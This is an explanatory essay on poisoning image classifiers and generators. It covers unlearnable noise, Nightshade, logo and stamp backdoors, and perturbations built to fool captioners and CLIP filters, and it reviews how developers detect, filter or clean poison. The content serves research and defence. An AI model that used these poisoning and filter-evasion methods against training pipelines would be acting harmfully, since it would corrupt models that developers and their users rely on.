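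Unlearnable noise may be less effective on larger pretrained models. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a CLIP image encoder on CIFAR-10. CLIP recognised 79.2% of the test pictures without fine-tuning and 90.5% after fine-tuning on clean pictures. Five older kinds of noise each lowered that result by less than one point. The team's own noise, which had held a network trained from scratch to 9%, lowered it to 86.2%. CLIP still learned a good deal from the perturbed pictures, since this was 7 points higher than without fine-tuning.

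### Undoing the noise

Adversarial training removes most of the effect of Huang's noise, even when every image carries it. With adversarial training, Huang and colleagues reported 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 79% when they made the noise three times as strong. They described the 85% as a drop of 10 points from ordinary training on clean data, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data too. Cai and colleagues measured 85.0% for adversarial training on clean images and 84.8% with Huang's noise, so the noise itself lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

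Adversarial training works because the program is allowed to change each pixel by as much as the noise did. During training, it can weaken the noise pattern added to dog pictures or replace it with something like the cat pattern, so the network can't rely on either. The labels are correct and the network being trained is the one the noise fools, so two of the three conditions for learning to ignore the noise are met from the start. The program meets the third by making suitable perturbations itself. Ordinary training on the same pictures lacks this step, so the network comes to depend on the noise.

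Measures that need much less computation can also work. In Liu and colleagues' tests, converting the pictures to greyscale raised accuracy with Huang's noise from 25% to 89%, the same as for clean pictures. Heavy JPEG compression raised it to 81%, against 84% for clean pictures. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy (2023)* instead changes the training schedule, gradually slowing learning from the network's early layers to its later ones. It reports that this defeated all the leading methods of the time.

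Researchers have responded with noise designed to survive each countermeasure. One approach from 2022 computes the noise against a network undergoing adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this noise held accuracy to 29% when the adversarial training used perturbations of up to 2/255, but accuracy was 83% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each picture, using the same position and value for every picture of a class. Adversarial training on these pictures gave 10.6% accuracy, compared with 83.0% on pictures with Huang's noise. The usual form of adversarial training covers small changes to every pixel, so it doesn't prepare a network for a large change to one. But data augmentation can remove the pixel. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 76% when they used a common form of augmentation that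 pastes patches of other pictures into the training pictures.

Cai and colleagues' noise resists more of these measures than any other in their tests. They noticed that most earlier noise sits in a picture's fine detail, so a *low-pass filter*, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, can weaken it. Such a filter raised accuracy under two older methods from 10–14% to more than 50%. At every step of computing their noise, they remove a random band of detail, anywhere from coarse to fine, so that the noise still works without it. The filter then left accuracy at 10%, and adversarial training left it at 11%. Combining the filter with heavy JPEG compression raised accuracy to 55%, still well below the 82% for clean pictures.

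Such noise is unlikely to stay effective, because a perturbed picture of a dog still visibly shows a dog. Liu and colleagues concede that there will always be some way for a model to relearn from the visible content, and they aim only to make this difficult.

### Why generators are different

A classifier can stop learning what dogs look like once it can predict the label from the pattern. An image generator has to reproduce the whole picture, and the pattern doesn't help it draw the ears, so its loss stays high until it has learned those too. Noise that makes a picture unlearnable for a classifier may therefore not stop a generator from learning to draw dogs.

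Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found evidence for this difference with naturally occurring shortcuts. One task was to decide whether people in celebrity photos were blond. Very few of the blond people were men, so ordinary classifiers tend to use gender as a clue. The researchers trained a latent diffusion model on the same photos and used it as a classifier. They added noise to a photo, had the model remove it under each label, and chose the label with the smallest error. On the group where each method did worst, the diffusion model was right 69% of the time and an ordinary classifier 51%. The diffusion approach also did better on the other three image datasets they tried.

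Their shortcuts had exceptions, such as blond men, but a class pattern on every picture has none. A diffusion model used as a classifier might therefore still rely on the pattern to choose a label. That would not stop it from learning what dogs look like, which is what matters for drawing one.

The reassuring results for mixed data don't carry over to generators either. If half of the dog pictures in a training set carry a pattern, a classifier can learn dogs from the clean half and ignore the pattern. But by the mixture formula, a generator trained on the same pictures should draw the pattern on half of its dogs.

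Random-guess accuracy is a natural benchmark for whether images are unlearnable for a classifier, but *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models (2023)* notes that "unlearnable" has no general definition for generative models. For example, a generator that draws convincing dogs covered in a faint grid has learned the concept, but its pictures may still be useless to the developer.

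## Shared patterns that generators learn to draw

Stock photographs are a real example of such a pattern. Getty Images, a picture agency, overlays a grey translucent banner with its name on every picture on its websites, according to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Only customers who buy a licence get a copy without the banner. Each picture also has a caption describing its subject. A scraper that copies these pages therefore collects pictures of footballers, film stars and beaches that all carry the same banner, whatever they show. If training taught generators to ignore common but irrelevant patterns, they should have learned not to draw this one.

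Stable Diffusion learned to draw watermarks. Getty sued Stability AI, the company that released the model, partly over generated pictures that bore its trade marks. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that the judge found watermarks identical to those of iStock, a Getty subsidiary, on generated pictures, but only one infringing copy of Getty's own watermark. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the infringements as limited instances from early versions of the model. The judge saw no evidence that any user in Britain had generated such a watermark, and thought it impossible to know how many exist. The case therefore establishes that a generator can learn to draw a watermark, but not how often it does so. If later versions draw fewer, that could be because they trained on different pictures.

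### Logos that no prompt mentions

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a generator draws a pattern that appears in its training images but not in their captions. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles. None of the captions described the toy, yet it appeared in every sample picture they then generated, even for prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

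The team invented eight logos for the main experiment, so that SDXL couldn't have been trained on them. A program looked for a place in each picture where the logo would seem natural, such as the side of a backpack, and painted it there in the picture's own style. The captions stayed the same. The team fine-tuned SDXL on either 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney or 78 tarot cards, then generated 100 pictures from new prompts without requesting a logo. A detection program counted the logos.

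| Training pictures with the logo | Outputs with the logo, Midjourney set | Outputs with the logo, tarot set | Passes through the data before a logo first appeared (Midjourney / tarot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 28 / 82 |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 20 / 43 |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 10 / 28 |

When the logo was in more of the training pictures, it appeared in more outputs and took less training to appear. The model showed no sign of learning to ignore it, even when every training picture had one. The logo's share of outputs was only 40 to 57% of its share of training pictures, whereas an ideal generator would match the two. That may be because the team trained only a small set of added weights for a limited time, and because their detector can miss heavily stylised logos. The models otherwise worked normally. On the Midjourney set, an automated score for how well pictures matched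 their prompts fell from 0.314 to 0.313.

The share of a concept's images that were poisoned again mattered more than the share of the whole dataset. When only pictures of backpacks carried the logo, poisoning 5% of the dataset put the logo in 48.5% of the backpacks the model drew, and poisoning 25% put it in 78.5%.

Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered pictures generated by the first. The second model also drew the logo, and drew it more often when the first model's logo rate was higher. A first model that put the logo in half of its pictures had about the same effect as a training set in which half of the pictures contained it. By the rates in the table, the second model would then draw the logo in roughly a quarter of its pictures. A logo could therefore fade over several generations of models if nobody added new pictures containing it, but only because each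 model had learned it incompletely.

The team also tried Nightshade's method. When every perturbed dog picture targeted the same cat picture, the model drew that cat even when the prompt asked for a dog playing in a pool. When the targets were different cats, the attack either stopped working or noticeably damaged the pictures. This comparison rests on sample pictures, not counts. If the result holds generally, it isn't enough for the target pictures to all show cats, because they also have to look alike.

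### A pattern too faint to see

Logos and watermarks are visible, so generators that reproduce them may not reproduce a perturbation that people can't see. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues tested this with GANs in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020). They wanted developers to be able to trace fake pictures to the model that made them, so they trained one network to hide a string of 100 bits in a picture and another to read it back. They hid the same string in every training picture, then trained five kinds of GAN in the usual way.

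The reader recovered 98 or 99% of the bits from the generated pictures in almost every test and 93% in the worst one, where guessing would give 50%. The hidden signal became visible only when the team magnified the changes tenfold, and it hardly affected picture quality. The largest increase in FID was 3.75, for a model that already scored 45. When the team added random noise to one generator's weights, its pictures deteriorated badly before the fingerprint became hard to read.

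Every training picture carried the perturbation, so this was the most favourable case for the idea that perturbations stop working once they become common. The outcome fits the earlier calculation, in which a fixed pattern present in every picture adds no variation but stays in the average.

Generators evidently don't learn every widespread perturbation. With two older hiding tools, which adjust the numbers in a JPEG file, the reader recovered only 51% and 53% of the bits from generated pictures, about what guessing would achieve. Yu and colleagues suggest that a deep network can pick up only patterns that another deep network has produced. Another possible explanation is that the older tools encode the same message through different changes in each picture, leaving no shared pattern to learn.

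### When the wrong picture replaces the mark

Pan and colleagues used pictures that had both a stamp and a wrong caption, so it is possible to see what happens to the shared pattern and to the wrong caption separately. The stamp was either a small black-and-white square or a faint Hello Kitty overlay. On ImageNette, the stamped pictures were captioned as garbage trucks, while the real garbage trucks never had a stamp. In each test, the team checked 1,000 generated pictures for both the stamp and the object.

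| | ImageNette, 5% | ImageNette, 10% | Caltech15, 5% | Caltech15, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the target caption | 31% | 47% | 41% | 58% |
| Wrong object, with stamp | 33.8% | 54.0% | 52.8% | 69.6% |
| Right object, with stamp | 16.4% | 19.4% | 37.6% | 24.4% |
| All outputs with stamp | 50.2% | 73.4% | 90.4% | 94.0% |

The percentages in the column headings are the share of pictures outside the target category that the team altered. As with correctly captioned pictures, the stamp was more common in the outputs than in the training pictures. Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification". The mixture formula doesn't predict it, because an ideal generator would put the stamp only on the wrong objects. The real model also put it on garbage trucks, a combination absent from its training pictures. The model had apparently learned two separate associations, one between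 the caption and the stamp and another, occasional one between the caption and other objects.

Most stamped outputs showed the right object at 1% poison but the wrong one at 10%. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition* and place it at around 5%. In physics, the term means an abrupt change at a critical point, as when water freezes, but their data don't show a change that abrupt. They tested only four levels of poison (1, 2, 5 and 10%), and at the two highest the rate of wrong objects roughly followed the poisoned share of the caption.

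A steady increase is enough to explain the switch. Suppose that the wrong-object rate equals the poisoned share $a$, and that a quarter of the correctly drawn pictures have the stamp, as on ImageNette at 5%. The two kinds of stamped picture are then equally common when

$$a = \frac{1-a}{4} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a = 20\%$$

On ImageNette, that corresponds to altering about 3% of the other pictures. A rising line crosses a falling one there, with no sudden change. Pan and colleagues also say that stamped pictures of the right object become rarer beyond the transition. Such pictures did become rarer on Caltech15 between 5 and 10%, but they became slightly more common on ImageNette.

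The results at 1% poisoning show a form of self-correction. An image classifier trained directly on the poisoned ImageNette pictures mistook 87% of pictures with the square stamp for garbage trucks, while one trained on the generator's pictures did so less than 1% of the time. The generator had kept the stamp but dropped most of the false link between other objects and the caption. When the team altered 5% of the pictures, however, the error rate fell only from 99% to 56%. With the Hello Kitty overlay on Caltech15, it fell only from 83% to 48%, even at 1%. This correction works best while the poison is rare, whereas vidarh predicted that it would improve as the poison spread.

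### Whether an invisible perturbation is only noise

One could object that a logo is real content, while Nightshade's perturbations mean nothing to people and should therefore count as noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to doubt this. They define a *feature* as any number that one can calculate from a picture $x$. With labels $y$ of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small perturbation $\delta$:

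$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. It helps a classifier tell real dogs from real cats, but a change to the image too small to see can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards the classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can perceive it.

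To find out whether such features exist, the team slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture until a standard classifier put it in a wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the labels looked wrong. The team then trained a new network on these pictures. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network still recognised 63.3% of ordinary test pictures. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

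The network must have learned what real cats look like partly from perturbations on pictures of other things. A perturbation towards "cat" can therefore contain some of the same information as ordinary pictures of cats. This information helps with clean data, so we shouldn't expect training to discard it as noise.

Such a perturbation can also poison a classifier while all the labels stay correct. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, derives this from the fixed-label experiment by renaming the classes. If someone perturbs every bird picture towards "cat" but keeps the label "bird", and treats the other classes likewise, the network learns to call real cats birds. Based on figures from Ilyas and colleagues, it would give the shifted label to 43.7% of ordinary pictures. This closely resembles Nightshade's method, except that it requires perturbing the entire training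 set.

### Perturbations that training does ignore

Nakkiran's main point supports the other side. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten similar networks still answered correctly. These fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds. Networks trained on the ordinary perturbations recognised 23.7% of normal pictures, compared with 2.5% for networks trained on the special ones. The networks trained on the special perturbations had learned from the visible content instead, and gave that content the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

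So a new network can ignore a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one particular network. If a poisoning tool relied on such quirks and its pictures had accurate captions, a different model could learn from the pictures normally. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all such perturbations contain features. They also noted that the perturbations that failed to transfer to other networks were the same ones from which a new network learned nothing useful.

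In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) also objected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. In the random-label experiment, a simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy, so such traces explain part of that result. In the stricter fixed-label experiment, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the traces don't explain that result.

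Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has such features by that definition. This is a problem for the theory, but it doesn't change what the networks learned.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of perturbation as ends of a spectrum. They compared how groups of identically trained networks respond to a perturbed picture. Very weak perturbations often exploited quirks of one network, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the whole group used. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary perturbations kept their effect 95% of the time, but 86% of the pictures perturbed with Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label.

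Nightshade's perturbations behave more like features by this standard, since they carried over to other generators. Non-robust features of the destination concept could also explain why the perturbations worked on DeepFloyd, a pixel model that could learn such features directly. This is a guess, though, because Crawford and colleagues studied only classifiers.

### What separates a poison from a feature

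*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that poisoned patterns can't be told apart from natural ones using the data alone. Defences often treat poisoned examples as outliers, which requires knowing what normal data looks like, but nobody has a precise description of how natural images are distributed.

The team illustrated the problem by pasting hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. All the labels stayed correct, and pictures of cats in hats are plausible, but the resulting classifier was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. Similarly, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet label it "tennis ball". The hat counts as an attack and the tennis ball as an ordinary feature only because of how each got into the data, which a training program has no record of.

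Any method of finding poison therefore needs a further assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the attacker's pattern, the trigger, is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly, on average, a model favours the given label for pictures with pattern $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training pictures have that pattern. The strength of the pattern is the effect of one more such picture:

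$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

They argue that a successful attack must raise $g$ from a low value with no poisoned pictures to a high value with all $p$ of them. The average strength over that range is $(g_\phi(p)-g_\phi(0))/p$, so the strength must be at least that large at some point. To measure it, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training picture affected the answers for the others.

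In seven of eight attacks, the measure separated poisoned from clean pictures almost perfectly. It failed in one of the attacks that poisoned 5% of the data, scoring 61 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Half of the dataset contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data raised the score to 99.

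That failure matters here because poisoned pictures can stop having any additional effect even when training has not begun to ignore them. In this case the model had learned the pattern almost completely, and gave the right answer for only 13% of pictures that carried it. After the team removed the most suspicious fifth of the training data and retrained, accuracy on those pictures rose to 83%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 87% to 83%.

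The justification for the assumption shows only that a trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned pictures, which may not be the number at which Khaddaj and colleagues measured it. It also doesn't rule out a stronger natural feature. The team accepts this, and argues that such a feature would make a better backdoor, so there would be no reason for a defence to target the attacker's trigger instead. But a developer would have a reason, because the model may need the natural feature. The team's own example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, for which each additional picture quickly improves accuracy. A filter based on strength could delete those pictures along with the poisoned ones.

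The assumption also suits a single trigger better than a widely used poisoning tool. If artists poison hundreds of words, each with its own target concept, there is no single strongest pattern to find. Poisoned pictures of a rare word would also have to stand out from pictures of the many legitimate subjects that a generator learns from only a few examples.

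## Removal by developers, and how common poison is in practice

Even if training does nothing to correct poison, a generator may draw ordinary dogs after its developer scraped thousands of Nightshade pictures, because the people who prepared the data may have removed those pictures, cleaned them or rewritten their captions before training. Critics of poisoning tools often cite such measures as evidence that poison corrects itself, but vidarh instead claimed that developers needn't look for poisoned images because training will deal with them. If developers do have to look, that claim is wrong, even if their search works well.

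### Ordinary filters

Some filters need no knowledge of the poisoning tool. A caption-matching filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each picture fits its caption, and discards the worst matches. A high-loss filter discards the pictures that an already trained generator predicts worst, because poison should contradict what a model trained on clean data has learned.

Shan and colleagues tested both filters on Nightshade pictures, at settings where each also discarded 10% of the clean pictures. Each filter caught 47% of the poison. Discarding pictures at random at the same rate would have caught 10%, so the filters did better than chance but missed more than half of the poison.

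Let $T$ be the fraction of poisoned pictures that a filter catches, $F$ the fraction of clean pictures that it discards by mistake, and $a$ the poisoned share before filtering. The share afterwards, $a'$, follows from

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{1-T}{1-F}$$

With Shan and colleagues' figures, the last factor is 0.59, so the filter lowers a poisoned share of 2% to 1.2% and one of 20% to 13%. The factor doesn't depend on how common the poison is, so artists could offset the filter by posting 1.7 times as many poisoned pictures.

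The number of clean pictures lost for each poisoned one removed does depend on how common poison is. If 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned, only about one in 210 of the discarded pictures is poisoned, and a developer who filtered LAION-Aesthetic this way would lose 60 million clean pictures. If a fifth of the dataset is poisoned, more than half of the discarded pictures are. A developer might therefore ignore a rare poison and start filtering once it spreads. Wider use would then make the tool less effective, but only because developers had started filtering.

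### New captions

Many developers now replace scraped captions with machine-written ones. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024 and found documentation of the training data for ten. Every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 had trained on machine-written captions.

Replacing web captions with ones written by a program should correct dirty-label poison before training starts, because the program will label a picture of a cat "cat", whatever the web page called it. Many of the experiments described earlier used mislabelled pictures, and those attacks are much less of a threat to a developer who rewrites every caption.

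But a Nightshade picture of a dog already has an accurate caption, so the captioning program writes "dog" again, and the picture's latent still resembles a cat picture's. Shan and colleagues found that new captions lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 6 percentage points.

Attackers can also target the captioning program. Wu and colleagues' perturbations made three popular captioners describe the wrong thing 71 to 93% of the time. The basic version worked less than 1% of the time on captioners it wasn't designed for, but a stronger version fooled Microsoft's commercial service in 42% of attempts and Google's in 45%.

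Wu and colleagues then tried four filters on the resulting pairs. The table compares them with the Nightshade tests.

| Filter | Nightshade pictures caught (10% of clean pictures lost) | Pictures that fool the captioner caught (5% of clean pictures lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Match between picture and caption | 47% | 100% |
| High loss | 47% | 45% |
| Picture quality | — | 6% |
| Caption quality | — | 1% |

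Caption matching caught all the captioner attacks because those captions were wrong. When the team designed perturbations that also fooled CLIP, the same filter caught only 6%. But the team knew exactly how the filter worked, whereas an artist has to post a picture before the developer chooses a filter. Wu and colleagues expect the clean pictures discarded by the high-loss filter to be mostly new or unusual ones, which a developer updating a model particularly needs.

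### Cleaning the pictures

A developer can also keep a suspicious picture and try to weaken its perturbation. The best evidence that this works comes from tests of tools that protect an artist's style. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth (which is meant to prevent fake pictures of real people) on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They protected 18 pictures by each artist, processed them with ready-made image tools, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the processed pictures.

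Five online workers then compared each generated picture with one from a model that had trained on the artist's unprotected work. If the protection no longer had an effect, they should choose each picture equally often, giving a score of 50%. With the best single method, the median artist's score was above 40% for all three tools. The method worked about as well for contemporary artists whose styles the base model had barely learned (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

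Part of the failure occurred without any cleaning. When Hönig and colleagues used a different fine-tuning program from the one in Glaze's original tests, the workers preferred the pictures based on protected art 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues read the original tests as implying at most 10%.

The study's judges weren't artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in the tools. The protection held up much better for some artists than for others. The Glaze team accepted that the best method was reasonably effective against version 1.1 of their tool. They later released version 2.1 to resist it, but the update can't change pictures that artists had already posted.

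Hönig and colleagues didn't test Nightshade. Since it targets the encoder much as Glaze does, similar processing would probably weaken it too. But the developer of a base model has hundreds of millions of pictures to clean, compared with 18 for someone copying one artist. Wu and colleagues needed more than 26 days on one older graphics card to clean 50,000 pictures with a diffusion model. At that rate, cleaning LAION-Aesthetic would take about 850 years on the same card.

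After the cleaning, the captioner mislabelled only 1.7% of the attackers' pictures. But the cleaning also damaged unpoisoned pictures. Captions written from the cleaned versions matched the originals so poorly that over a quarter of the dataset would have failed a commonly used matching threshold. A developer therefore has good reason to find the poisoned pictures first and clean only those.

### Detectors trained on the tool's own output

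Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a detector for poisoned pictures. They altered pictures with the publicly available protection tools and trained a network to estimate the perturbation in a picture. A developer can use the estimate to flag a picture or to remove the perturbation. In their tests, the detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones.

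Of the roughly 12,000 pictures needed to poison "dog" in LAION-Aesthetic, an ordinary filter that catches 47% would leave about 6,400, while a detector that catches 99.98% would leave two or three.

LightShed did less well in an outside test. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes running an unmodified copy of it on pictures made from nine originals in different styles. LightShed flagged 93.8% of the pictures with Nightshade, 50% of those with Glaze, and all of those with both. These percentages are rough because there were so few originals. Still, removing 93.8% of the 12,000 dog pictures would leave about 740, far fewer than the attack needs.

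The same study found that the perturbations follow the content of the picture and have a regular structure, unlike random noise, which is why they can be detected. It also found that the structure is easier to detect when an artist applies both Nightshade and Glaze, as the laboratory advises. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, the illustrator Mignon Zakuga says she runs every picture through Nightshade and then Glaze, the order Zhao recommends.

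LightShed also gives a new answer to RubberElectrons's question about pristine data. A developer who has the poisoning tool can alter any clean picture and keep both copies, making as many pairs as training requires. The detector learns from these pairs, in which the right answer is known.

Wide use of a poisoning tool can lead developers to defeat it in this way, without the generator correcting anything. Any developer can download a tool that is available to millions of artists and use it to produce unlimited training examples for a detector. The detector would work just as well if no artist had ever posted a poisoned picture, but the tool's popularity gives developers a reason to build one. A popular tool may therefore fail, as vidarh predicted, though not because its output fills training sets.

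A tool that only a small group had would be harder to detect this way, and the modified versions that Zhao expected artists to make might be too. The poisoned latents for a word must be consistent with one another to be effective, but the pixel changes that produce them could in principle vary more than they do now. Nobody appears to have tested LightShed on home-made variants of Nightshade.

Secrecy may not help for long, however. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose image models could remove six kinds of protection without any examples from the protection tools. In a user study on Mist, these models gave better results than LightShed. Newer and larger models removed more, so this threat should grow even if nobody studies the protections. The researchers also adapted two protections to try to make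 them survive the method, but both failed. The six were watermarks and defences against face manipulation, style mimicry and untraceable copying, so it is still unknown whether the method would remove a concept poison such as Nightshade.

### Poison as a do-not-train signal

An artist may not mind if a developer detects the poison. Shan and colleagues say that if a good detector existed, Nightshade would function as a "do-not-train" signal.

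Many artists would be satisfied if developers left their pictures alone, which doesn't require damaging anyone's model. Patringenaru, writing for the University of California, reports a survey of 203 visual artists in which close to 80% had tried to keep their work out of training data and 96% wanted a tool to deter programs that collect it.

The reply assumes that developers discard what they detect. LightShed can also remove the perturbation and return a picture fit for training, so developers can detect the artist's signal and ignore it. Foerster said in a University of Cambridge statement that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. Whether developers discard or clean such pictures will depend on how much they want them. A few thousand pictures of ordinary dogs are easy to replace, but the only pictures of a new character may be worth cleaning.

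Good detection also undermines Nightshade's aim of making unlicensed data so costly that developers pay for licences. An ordinary filter that discards a tenth of the clean data is a considerable expense, but a detector that almost never makes a mistake costs little more than the computing time to run it. A developer with such a detector could respect every artist's signal and still have no reason to pay for the rest of the data.

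### How much poison is out there

The only large numbers available are download counts. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in five days. By March 2025, Nightshade's total had passed 2 million and Glaze's had passed 5 million, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). Later that year, the two tools together had over 8.8 million downloads, according to the LightShed project's website.

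Most of those downloads were of Glaze, which isn't designed to damage a base model. Downloads also overcount users, because people download new versions and install the software on more than one computer. The number of treated pictures is hard to infer from downloads too, because some people never use the software while others treat every picture they post. Scientific American reports that a single picture can take hours to process, which must discourage some people. In Patringenaru's survey, two-thirds of the artists had used Glaze, but 60% had also cut back on what they shared online, so the people most likely to protect their pictures may be posting fewer of them.

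Download counts allow a rough guess at how common poisoned pictures might be. If each of 2 million Nightshade downloads led to ten posted pictures, and a scraper found them all, it would collect 20 million poisoned pictures. That is 0.4% of a collection of 5 billion pictures, or 0.1% of one with 20 billion.

Such small shares of a dataset could still be dangerous for particular words. Nightshade's users are artists, so their pictures probably include far more dragons than garbage trucks. About 620,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, or 0.1%, have captions that mention dragons or something closely related. At the 2% rate that Shan and colleagues measured, an attack on "dragon" would take about 12,500 poisoned pictures, or one for every 160 downloads of Nightshade. Artists could plausibly have posted enough already to affect a model trained on a collection of that size, provided that a scraper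 found the pictures and no filter removed them.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the share of Nightshade or Glaze pictures in any scraped dataset. That share can also change after a dataset is released. As *How do data owners say no?* (2025) explains, the people who release these datasets usually publish captions and web addresses, and each developer has to download the pictures. If an artist replaces a clean picture with a poisoned one at the same address, anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the poisoned version, even if the list of addresses is years older than Nightshade.

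There is no good public evidence of damage to a commercial generator. Neither Chicago magazine's profile of the laboratory nor the project's home page, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, names one that Nightshade has harmed. Damage may still have occurred. A company that discovered poison in its model would have little reason to announce it, and a user who got an odd image would probably blame the model in general rather than poisoning.

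Developers' own statements don't show how common poison is in their training data or whether they remove it. The University of Cambridge mentions that OpenAI announced limits in 2025 on prompts asking for the styles of living artists, but limits on users' requests give no information about poison in the training data. The documentation that Wu and colleagues surveyed shows that developers rewrite captions, which they began doing because better captions produce better models. Shan and colleagues told four companies about Nightshade in advance, so at least those companies had time to prepare.

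Researchers could now estimate how many scraped images are poisoned by running a detector such as LightShed on a random sample from a recent scrape. The detector would have to almost never flag a clean picture. If 0.1% of the sample were poisoned and the detector wrongly flagged another 0.1%, the estimate would be twice the true figure. LightShed made no such mistakes in its developers' tests, but a web scrape may contain kinds of pictures that those tests did not include.
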